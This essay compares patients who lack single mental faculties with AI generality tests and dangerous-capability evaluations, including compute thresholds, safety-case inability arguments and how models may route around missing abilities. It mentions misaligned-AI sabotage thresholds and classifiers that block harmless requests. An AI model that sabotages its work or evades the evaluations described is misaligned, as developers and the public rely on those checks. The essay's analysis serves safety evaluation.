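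People born without a hemisphere can function well. Nahm and colleagues describe a ten-year-old girl with no right cortex who went to an ordinary school, roller-skated and rode a bicycle, and a 36-year-old man with almost no left hemisphere whose language was normal. Doctors found the missing tissue because of her twitching and his headaches. People with no symptoms may never have a scan, while those with severe disabilities almost certainly will, so published cases can overstate or understate the usual harm.

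Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, looked for signs of reorganisation in six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. When a healthy person rests in a scanner, activity rises and falls together within certain groups of brain areas, called networks. The team compared the six with healthy people scanned on the same machine and with a larger sample of 1,482. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks at normal strength, but more communication between them. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same increase in a high-functioning man whose surgery followed a stroke in adulthood, so the increase does not depend on early injury.

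The extra communication might be how these people compensate, or just a side effect of the surgery. The networks do not prove that the abilities survived. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* describes patients whose surgeons had disconnected the diseased hemisphere and left it in place. The isolated hemisphere still showed the familiar networks, with weaker links inside them, even though it could no longer contribute to anything the patients did.

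### Missing tissue and missing faculties

None of these people clearly lacked a mental faculty. The student could remember, plan and speak, so his case cannot show whether general intelligence needs those abilities. H.M. and EVR lost much less brain tissue but are much better evidence, because each lost an ability that psychologists could identify and test.

The comparison with H.M. also shows why the amount of remaining brain tissue is a poor guide to ability. A person with one hemisphere still has one hippocampus and can usually form new memories. H.M. kept most of both hemispheres but lost much of the hippocampus on each side, so he had more brain tissue but much more trouble forming new memories.

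Large studies of healthy people have found correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and scores on mental tests, so brain volume accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

### Model size and training compute

Researchers also try to infer the ability of AI systems from their size, and have two main measures of it. A model's parameter count is the number of weights it has. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly

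C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Both measures predict ability well when nothing else changes. Gwern notes that networks of the same kind improve steadily as researchers make them larger. This is stronger evidence than any we have about brains, because researchers can build one network design at many sizes but can't vary the size of people's brains in the same way. But two networks of the same size and design can still end up with noticeably different abilities because of chance differences in training.

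GPT-5 did much worse on the imagery puzzles when it used minimal reasoning, although its parameter count was the same. The amount of computing a model uses to answer a question can matter as much as what went into training it.

Training methods improve too. In Prime Intellect's contest, the human record matched the starting method's result in about a fifth fewer training steps. OpenAI apparently did something similar on a much larger scale, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than the older and generally weaker GPT-4.5.

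Compressed models weaken the link further. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, into several smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion. That smallest model solved 84% of a standard set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 75%, but it scored only 34% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. So a small model can match a large one on the kind of problem it was distilled for and still do much worse on others, much as some of Darie's patients had high IQs but were slow and disorganised.

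Gwern points out that engineers often can't get the same result by training the small model from scratch, without the large one as a teacher. A small model's own training compute therefore leaves out most of the computing that produced its abilities.

### Legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and also counts the compute used in later fine-tuning.

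A distilled model can fall far below either line and still have many of its teacher's abilities. Models below a fixed line also become more capable as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls eightfold in two years, so a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations would match one trained two years earlier with 10²⁵.

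Legislators still have good reasons to use compute. Developers can estimate it before training starts, it is harder to dispute than ability, and a compute threshold exempts almost every small company. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which models to test first, but it is a poor substitute for the tests. Similarly, a doctor who sees enlarged ventricles on a scan might order cognitive tests. The European law allows for the limits of compute: the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold does not pose such a risk.

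Putting a capable model below the line is the more serious error, because the model may reach the public without anyone having to check what it can do. The opposite error, putting a weak model above the line, only creates some unnecessary work for its developer.

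## How human patients would score on tests of AI generality

Training compute can help a regulator choose which models to test, but someone still has to decide what to test them on. Two research groups have each proposed a list of ten mental abilities for judging how general an AI system is. Both took their lists from research on people, so we can ask how patients who lack a mental faculty would score.

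### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapted their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that most major intelligence tests now follow. Each ability on their list is worth 10 points.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
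|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | spelling, comprehension, essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | logic, pattern puzzles, other people's beliefs, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Memory storage | recalling new material days later | 0 | 0 |
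| Memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising, making and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, reacting and calculating quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability splits into smaller items, many with a pass mark. A system earns 4 points for not inventing facts if, with web search turned off, fewer than 5% of its answers to a set of short factual questions are false. It earns 1 point for adapting to a rule that changes without warning if it makes fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which H.M. also took. For the memory storage items, the tester must start a new session and turn off external tools. In one item, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experience.

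In people, scores on pattern puzzles predict scores on most other mental tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that this holds for AI, so they gave reasoning the same weight as the other abilities. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as drawing as many different designs as possible in a minute.

The 57% is out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, although several stronger models had come out since. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition is a list of tasks and not a fixed set of questions. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the remaining gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a shift on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

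### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then working out what percentage of the people the system beats in each of ten faculties. They don't propose a total score. They would keep the tasks private, so that no system has trained on the answers, and have an outside party check the tasks. So far the team has illustrated the method only with made-up systems.

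The paper describes three possible results. A system that scores below the human median on any of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. A system that scores above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

The two lists overlap less than their length suggests. Working memory is a tenth of the score for Hendrycks and colleagues, but for the DeepMind team it is one of six parts of executive functions. Hendrycks's list gives speed 10 points but has no separate category for attention or metacognition. The DeepMind team would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. The team's list includes prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something when the moment comes. Shallice and Burgess's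 patients failed at this when they kept doing sums and forgot to switch tasks.

### Scoring the patients

Most real patients have other weaknesses too. K.F., for example, read at the level of a child of about nine. We can isolate the effect of one deficit by starting with a hypothetical person who would otherwise score 100% and subtracting the points lost to that deficit.

A person with H.M.'s amnesia could score at most 90%, because he would lose all 10 points for memory storage, where every item depends on recalling something after a long delay. He would probably also fail the questions about a three-hour film and a long document, which would lower his score further. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, and they advise testers to report all ten scores and not just the total.

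That advice does not help with J.C. His diary and watch alarm count as external tools, so he gets the same 90% and the same profile as H.M., even though J.C. lived alone and earned his own living while H.M. needed constant care. Giving memory more weight would lower both scores equally.

People born blind lack something that the scoring treats as a large part of intelligence. They could not do some items in their current form, such as recognising images, recalling a diagram and following a stream of pictures while listening to a stream of sounds. Other items mix pictures with words or sounds, and how many points they would lose on these depends on whether the tester will describe a geometry diagram or replace a flash with a beep.

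| Ability | Points lost because the item needs sight | Further points lost if the tester allows no substitute for pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 10 | 0 |
| Working memory | 5 | 1 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Memory retrieval | 2 | 0 |
| Memory storage | 1 | 4 |
| Speed | 1 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 13 |

A person born blind who was perfect at everything else would therefore score between 66% and 79%, well below a sighted person with H.M.'s amnesia. Yet many people born blind go to university, hold jobs and run households, and H.M. could do none of these after his operation. Burnell and colleagues handle blindness better because they note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though they would still have to decide how much vision counts towards perception.

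S.A. would do far worse than a blind person, because most of the questions are in sentences. He would lose nearly all the points for knowledge, reading and writing, and for reasoning problems set in words. He could keep most of the points for vision and speed, and for mathematics written in symbols. If the tester explained every task with gestures, a person with his loss of language and no other weakness might reach about 40%. That is below GPT-5's score, though S.A. himself solved matrix puzzles better than about 99% of people his age.

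EVR would lose almost no points. The planning point depends on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer, such as scheduling a trip between cities with fixed flights. Even a person with his deficit who failed both the planning tasks and the card sorting would score 98%.

| Deficit | Score out of 100 | Faculties probably below the human median | What happened outside these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
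| No mental imagery | 99–100 | none | many have demanding careers |
| EVR's frontal damage | 98–100 | none on tasks with clear rules, executive functions on open-ended ones | lost his savings, jobs and marriages |
| K.F.'s verbal span | 90–95 | perhaps none | learned lists of words normally |
| H.M.'s amnesia | at most 90 | memory, learning | needed constant care |
| J.C.'s amnesia | at most 90 | memory, learning | lived alone and supported himself |
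| Jon's childhood amnesia | about 90 | memory, learning | worked as a gardener's assistant, with difficulty |
| Blindness from birth | 66–79 | perception, if vision counts | often study, work and live independently |
| S.A.'s loss of language | about 40 | perception, generation, others tested in words | solved matrices and did arithmetic |
| GPT-5 (actual score) | 57 | no published profile | |

The scores are rough because they depend on how a tester would adapt each item. K.F.'s range depends on whether someone who can hold only one word at a time in short-term memory could write down a recording of speech. But no reasonable adaptation would rank these people by how well they managed their lives. EVR, whose life fell apart, is near the top of the table, and people born blind, who generally manage better than he did, are near the bottom.

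DeepMind's list could do better at detecting EVR's impairment because it includes goal maintenance and prospective memory, but that depends on the tasks. A frontal patient would probably fall well below the median on a test like Shallice and Burgess's, where nobody tells the person when to switch tasks, but would look normal on a tower puzzle. Burnell's team want varied formats, including tasks with open responses and several steps, which leaves room for tests like Shallice and Burgess's.

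### How many healthy people would pass

Few people beat the human median on ten faculties at once. If the faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of doing so would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Mental abilities do go together, so the true figure is higher. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. We can then write a person's score on each faculty, measured from the median, as

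score = G + E

where G is the same for all ten of that person's faculties and E differs from one to the next. All eleven numbers (one G and ten Es) are independent draws from the same bell curve. The person beats the median on a faculty when G + E is above zero, which means that E is greater than −G. The curve is symmetrical, so −G is just another draw from it. The person beats the median on all ten faculties exactly when −G is the smallest of eleven draws, and each draw is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

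Even if every pair correlated at 0.8, only about 23% of people would pass. If passing required the 99th percentile on all ten, only about one person in 100,000 would pass at a correlation of 0.5.

Taken literally, the phrase "significant cognitive weaknesses" would apply to ten out of eleven adults. Burnell and colleagues presumably have larger gaps in mind. But even if only a score in the lowest 5% counts as a weakness, about one adult in four would have at least one under the same model. The French civil servant with an IQ of 75 would probably fall below the median on most of the ten faculties, yet he had a job and a family. So a score below the median on a single faculty is not a sign that a system lacks general intelligence, though it may still help developers decide what to fix.

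Full marks on the other list are also rare. A median adult would get only 2 of the 4 points for pattern puzzles, since the other 2 require a score in the top tenth. To pass one memory item, a system must recall at least 90% of 10 to 20 words after two days' worth of other experience, and few healthy adults could do that after seeing the words once. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a highly proficient person, not just someone with a degree. The gap between GPT-5 and a typical graduate was therefore smaller than 43 points, though nobody has published a human average.

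### Workarounds in people and machines

Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of a strength to make up for a serious weakness. Their main example is the context window. Developers feed a model an entire codebase because it cannot learn and remember it. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and in their view fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They think searching a database similarly hides unreliable recall and the lack of any memory of the system's own experience. They worry that people will mistake such workarounds for real breadth and misjudge how close AGI is.

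Patients use workarounds too, and some work much better than others. K.F.'s broke down when the digits came quickly, while MX's way of comparing the cube figures was as accurate as anyone's. J.C.'s notes and alarms supported him for years, but they took up a good deal of his time every day. A workaround is therefore not necessarily brittle. To find out whether it is, a tester has to speed up the task, make it longer or remove an aid, and see when performance drops.

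Judged this way, the claim about context windows is a reasonable prediction that testers can check with tasks lasting weeks. The claim about external memory is weaker. The same paper suggests that a true long-term memory might be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A file of notes that did the same job would be ruled out only because of how it works. Healthy adults keep calendars and shopping lists without anyone concluding that they have no memory.

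The paper is also somewhat inconsistent about tools. A system may search the web for the point on current affairs, but not for the points on inventing facts. Both rules make sense, since no one can know today's news without looking it up, but they mean that a tester has to decide question by question whether to allow tools.

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing whole systems, because companies often don't disclose how their products work inside and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testing the bare model would also reveal little about how the product behaves. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. They suggest that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

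That rule would treat J.C. fairly, but he would still score below average on memory. Notes would help him, but they would help everyone else too, and other people can also remember what their notes leave out. An employer would care more about his absolute performance, such as whether he delivers an order on the right day, than about his rank. A score that only ranks a system against people with the same tools can hide that those tools have made a weakness unimportant.

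It can also be hard to say what counts as the AI system being tested. One commenter on the Leiter Reports philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that no natural boundary separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one person's conversation with a model from someone else's. On this view, companies drew the boundaries when they named their products. The point applies well to memory tests. A tester who counts a single conversation as the system will find that it forgets everything when the conversation ends, while one who also counts the model's stored files may find that it remembers last week. Testers rarely face this choice with patients, though J.C.'s organiser could almost be counted as part of him.

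Testing people both with and without their usual tools gives more information than either test alone. The score with the tools predicts ordinary performance, and the drop without them shows how much the person depends on them. For example, a researcher would learn more about J.C.'s memory by also observing him on a day when he left his watch at home.

### Is a mind only as strong as its weakest part?

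Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores for the ten abilities together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. This does not fit their comparison of a mind to an engine, which is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". If the weakest ability set the total score, GPT-5 and H.M. would both score 0%.

H.M. is evidence against a strict version of the engine analogy. He could not store new memories, but his IQ stayed above average, so the missing faculty did not hold back his reasoning. He is also evidence against simply adding up abilities, because he needed constant care, and someone who had lost only a tenth of his abilities should not need that. How much a missing faculty matters depends on the task. A car without headlights drives normally by day but hardly at all on a dark road, so its top speed is a poor guide to what it can do at night.

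A better argument for the analogy concerns several weaknesses at once. J.C. made up for his poor memory with the planning ability that EVR had lost, so a person with both deficits could not compensate in that way. The combined effect of two weaknesses could therefore be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Researchers sought out these patients because each had a single deficit, whereas current AI systems are uneven across many abilities. GPT-5 lost points in eight of the ten abilities. The cases of H.M., S.A. and the others therefore show that a mind need not have every faculty, but they give little reason to expect a system with eight weaknesses to manage as well as a person with one.

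### From a weak faculty to a failed task

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind hypothesize that a weak faculty leads to failures at real tasks, but they acknowledge that this still needs evidence. They write that researchers "still have much to learn" about how specific faculties relate to performance in the real world, and that empirical work must show how much each one matters. They expect, for example, that a system that cannot plan would struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding would struggle with complex interactions between people.

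The frontal patients had trouble with errands and financial plans, which supports the first expectation. But planning tests with a fixed goal did not reveal the problem, so a high planning score is only weak evidence of success, even though a low one may predict failure.

EVR's case makes the second expectation less certain. He answered questions about awkward social situations well but handled them badly in his own life, so a high score for social understanding may measure only what someone knows about such situations.

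The patients are most informative about memory. H.M. and J.C. show that how much memory loss impairs a person depends on the task and on how well the person uses notes, and a percentile for memory captures neither. A study that tested a few hundred people with brain injuries on the two lists, then followed their work and home lives for a year, could measure how scores relate to daily life in humans. The result might not carry over to AI, where the same team expects some human faculties to be irrelevant and some new ones to appear.

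Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a system on the actual job before deploying it. For EVR, that would have meant a trial month as an accountant, and an employer would have learned far more from it than from his IQ.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They take general intelligence to mean breadth across many fields and real depth in them. In their view, it does not require perfection, mastery of every field, human ways of thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these. Eddy Chen, a philosopher, told Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

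The four sort their evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson notes that in a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier covers olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. In February 2026 the four placed the best models in the first two tiers, and they argue that nobody should have to reach the third to count as generally intelligent.

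The patients support the premise that no single ability on a list of human abilities is essential to general intelligence. Chen's team give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was plainly intelligent. The scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leaves out physical skills, but a person with his disability would still lose all 6 points for fluency, because those tests count the answers given in about a minute, and about 9 of the 10 points for speed. He would also lose 3 points for voice, which require him to sound natural and converse without long delays. He would score about 82% even with full marks on everything else.

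The patients call the evidence into question. In conversation, olympiad problems and doctoral-level questions, an examiner has already decided what the problem is, and a person like EVR can do well at them. The four argue that we infer general intelligence in other people from what they say and do, and should treat machines the same way. But we also see how people live, and anyone who knew EVR at home would have judged him differently from someone who saw only his test results.

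In a posted reply, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the 100-point definition, makes the broader objection that benchmarks cannot show generality at all. EVR's case supports the objection well, at least for benchmarks with clear rules. The objection goes too far if it covers every possible test, because the errands in the London shopping street were also a test, and they revealed the problem within an afternoon.

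Chen's team also answer the objection that language models can't be intelligent because they have no sense of self. K.C.'s case suggests that general intelligence does not require memories of one's own past. But he still knew who he was, as did the other patients, so their cases can't show whether a mind could be generally intelligent with no sense of self at all. A commenter on Leiter Reports adds that companies have trained models to say they are not conscious, so a model's statements about itself are weak evidence either way.

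Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models do not set their own goals by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. An oracle could be intelligent, but a person who does well only when someone else supplies the next question closely resembles Shallice and Burgess's patients. Whether such a person has general intelligence depends on whether the definition includes managing daily life. If it does, the oracle does not meet it.

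Models also invent facts. Chen's team reply that people have false memories and biases too, and that newer models invent facts less often. Jon's mistake about the lift is a fair example of a false memory, but it concerned only his own past. A model can make a similar error on any subject, including ones its user knows nothing about, so the practical risk is greater.

Some critics reject judging intelligence by behaviour. A philosopher commenting on Leiter Reports points out that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle respond correctly to any typed question without being intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and we can reasonably use that knowledge. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, similarly argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text already explains what they do. To establish AGI, he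 would want behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

Vannacci's standard is too strict. If scientists one day understood every step by which neurons produced G.S.'s answers to the number puzzles, he would still have worked out 39 of the 40 rules. Nobody can tell which problems a model will solve just from knowing that it predicts the next word. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego authors, says that researchers built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

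The commenter's point is stronger, because how someone reaches an answer affects what else they can do, as MX's response times showed. But it is an argument for harder and less familiar tests, and it does not show how a model would perform on them.

Another objection is that intelligence is an inner state. *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published by Tech Policy Press, suggests that this state makes discernment possible and includes an impulse to create and resolve doubt. Aphantasia gives a small reason not to tie an ability too closely to an inner experience. MX, who had aphantasia, could compare rotated shapes accurately without the mental pictures that most people seem to use. But he had lost only one kind of experience, so his case cannot rule out that some inner state is necessary.

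Goldfeder and colleagues, also in February 2026, make a different criticism, that human intelligence is itself specialised. The patients give this some support, because a small injury can take away the ability to form new memories or use grammar and leave the rest intact, as we would expect if the brain consists partly of specialised systems. Both lists of ten abilities come from studies of humans, so people were bound to look general on them. Johnson mentions the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. If a list came from studies of octopuses, every human would score zero on that ability.

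A person built from specialised parts can still be general in the ordinary sense. J.C. had lost one of those parts and used the others to build his own system. If human generality lies in that kind of adaptation, and not in a complete set of abilities, the most informative test of an AI system would be to remove one of its abilities and see how it responds.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "AGI" means. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No individual human, healthy or not, could meet that standard. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Replacement AI" for a similar standard, AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and reserve "AGI" for AI that matches one educated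 adult. They point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd answers no under the most prominent definitions, because AI is superhuman at some mental tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. S.A. also has an uneven profile, since he is better than nearly everyone his age at matrices and worse than nearly everyone at following a sentence. So an uneven profile cannot by itself disqualify a system. The number of weaknesses matters, and so does whether the strengths can make up for them.

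By contrast, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) argues that OpenAI's Astra meets a definition of AGI the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, though such systems do not yet adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague would. H.M. could not do those things either, and J.C. could do them only partly, with help from his notes. For anyone deciding whether to hire a person or deploy a system, knowing about those two missing abilities is more useful than knowing whether the label "general intelligence" applies.

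## What uneven abilities mean for dangerous-capability evaluations

Before releasing an AI model, developers try to find out what harm it could do, or could help someone else do. They use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for the abilities that a serious harm would require. A missing ability counts against a system in the debate about AGI, but in these evaluations it counts in the system's favour, because a model that cannot do something dangerous is easier to release. Misjudging a gap before a release can put the public at risk, whereas in the AGI debate it leads to a wrong label.

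### From a feared harm to a threshold

Developers begin with a particular harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and ask who might attempt it and what steps they would have to take from start to finish. They test how much a model helps with each step. They also set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs safeguards before release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework last revised in July, has four such thresholds. With each release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks, in which it reports where the model stands against the thresholds. The first three judgements in the table come from its system cards of September 2026, and the last comes from an amended share prospectus of 10 November. In the third row, a misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did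 not intend.

| Threshold | What would meet it | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | met |
| New chemical or biological weapons | replacing the rare specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | not met |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | enough access and skill that sabotage leading to a catastrophe is plausible | risk of catastrophe low |
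| Automated research | replacing all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | met, on expected progress |

The safeguards for known weapons include classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also reserves some uses for vetted customers, pays people who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights from theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development inside the company and search the logs for signs of trouble.

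Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, lists three kinds of biology test. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what they receive. In an uplift trial, some people do a task with the model and others do it without. Automated tests are sets of problems that a computer can grade. Developers often run such tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, because they can't judge a model's ability from a refusal.

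Turning the results into a decision takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic admits it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says the company gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but wants to know what score would have led to a different decision.

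A list of thresholds, like a list of faculties, can leave out the ability that matters most. None of the four thresholds concerns hacking, yet Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking skills, and noted that its policy did not require the restriction.

### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could justify releasing an advanced AI system by making a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that strong control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have vouched for it. The first is called the inability argument.

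Serious harm takes many steps, so developers can argue that a model falls short of a danger threshold by finding one step it cannot help with, and they rarely claim that it can do nothing dangerous. Anthropic makes this kind of argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It had found weaknesses in an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, that it considered "disqualifying" for the threshold on new weapons. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them, and Anthropic concluded that this model also could not replace scarce human experts.

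The argument works only if nobody can avoid the step, the people who might do harm cannot do it themselves or get help with it elsewhere, and the model really cannot help with it. A test of the model provides evidence only about the last condition.

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, another 2024 paper, predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to do dangerous tasks and that later ones mostly would not, because models would eventually cross the thresholds. It was right about the direction. When models failed at most steps of a dangerous task, a developer could misjudge one step and still correctly conclude that the model couldn't complete the task. By late 2026, the inability argument often depends on a few remaining weaknesses, so a mistake about any of them matters much more.

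### Five steps and one weak one

Suppose a harmful task has five steps, and a model succeeds at the first four 95% of the time but at the last only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with a probability of

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

If a newer model raises the last figure to 0.9 and improves at nothing else, the result is about 0.73. The average of the five scores rises only from 0.78 to 0.94. The table shows other variations.

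| Situation | Average of the five scores | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.1 | 0.78 | 8% |
| The same step raised to 0.9 | 0.94 | 73% |
| One step at 0.1, with ten tries at it | 0.78 | 53% |
| One step at 0.1, but someone else does it perfectly | 0.78 | 81% |
| Two steps at 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.9% |
| Two steps at 0.1, one of them then raised to 0.9 | 0.77 | 8% |

An average is therefore a bad guide to danger, just as the 100-point total was a bad guide to how well patients managed their lives. The models in the first and last rows have almost the same average and the same chance of success, but the one in the last row started from a far safer position. A developer gets no warning when a model has a single weakness, but gets some when it has two unrelated ones, because fixing one still leaves the model unlikely to succeed at the task.

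Mowshowitz has a similar worry about real models. Each new one has done slightly better than the last on Anthropic's biology tests. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the remaining failures and produce a sudden jump, and Anthropic's method may not detect it in advance.

The steps of a real task are seldom independent. A tester measuring step four usually gives the model a correct result from step three. In the real task, the model would have to work from its own result, including any errors nobody had noticed, and multiplying the five scores would then overestimate its chance of completing the task. But if the model gets through the last step on only 10% of all attempts at the task, its chance of completing the task in one attempt cannot exceed 10%, however the steps depend on each other.

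Retrying can change the answer more than dependence does. Someone who makes ten independent tries at a step with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But a score of 10% could mean that every user succeeds one time in ten, or that one user in ten always succeeds because they know something the others don't. In the second case, retrying doesn't help the other nine. To tell the two cases apart, testers need to repeat the test with the same user and with different ones.

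How much retrying helps also depends on whether people can tell that they have failed, and on the consequences of failing. In software, failures are usually obvious and have minor consequences. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, OpenAI gives its models 16 attempts at each of its simulated network attacks and reports whether any succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass such a test about 81% of the time. This scoring seems reasonable for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it would exaggerate the danger from one whose first failure raises an alarm.

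### Getting past a missing ability

J.C., the amnesic former law student, would have failed any test of forming new memories. A tester applying the inability argument would have predicted that he could not support himself, on the grounds that self-employment requires remembering what customers ordered. He supported himself by using alarms and notes. MX could still compare rotated figures after he lost his mental images. A failed test of a faculty therefore shows that one way of reaching a goal is unavailable, and the tester still has to find out whether another way would work.

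A model might make up for a missing ability with a file of notes, a search tool or many attempts. Testers can check for this by giving the model the aids and time that a determined user would. If its performance rises sharply, the weakness behind the original failure would not stop such a user.

Good scores on the parts of a task can also hide failure on the whole. EVR would probably have passed a test on every component of an accountant's job, and the architect P.F. understood what the laboratory needed but could not design it. In safety testing, this makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger also does harm, though usually less than releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, which may include a scientist's legitimate questions.

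The latest test of expert teams shows a pattern like P.F.'s. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to develop a proposal with Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths, a group of metals. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

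Anthropic attributes some of this to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. A benchmark of literature searches or calculations would not have revealed the problem, because the model was very good at both.

People can supply an ability that a model lacks, which is the possibility most easily overlooked in an inability argument. The frontal patients did better when someone else decided what came next. In the example above, a user who succeeds at the fifth step 90% of the time would complete the task 73% of the time with the original model's help, the same rate as if the model itself had improved. Whether that model is safe depends on who uses it, because it gives little help to a novice who is stuck on the last step and a great deal to an expert who had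 no time for the first four.

In Anthropic's exercise, the best report came from a team of phage specialists and was still not very feasible. This is evidence against the idea that a competent person can easily fill the gaps in a model's abilities. But the threshold concerns teams with millions of dollars, which would work for much longer than the exercise's 16 hours.

In May 2026, early users of hacking-capable models described a similar dependence on people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend more on how well people direct the models and check their work than on fully autonomous hacking. These accounts came from defenders, but attackers can also direct models and check their work.

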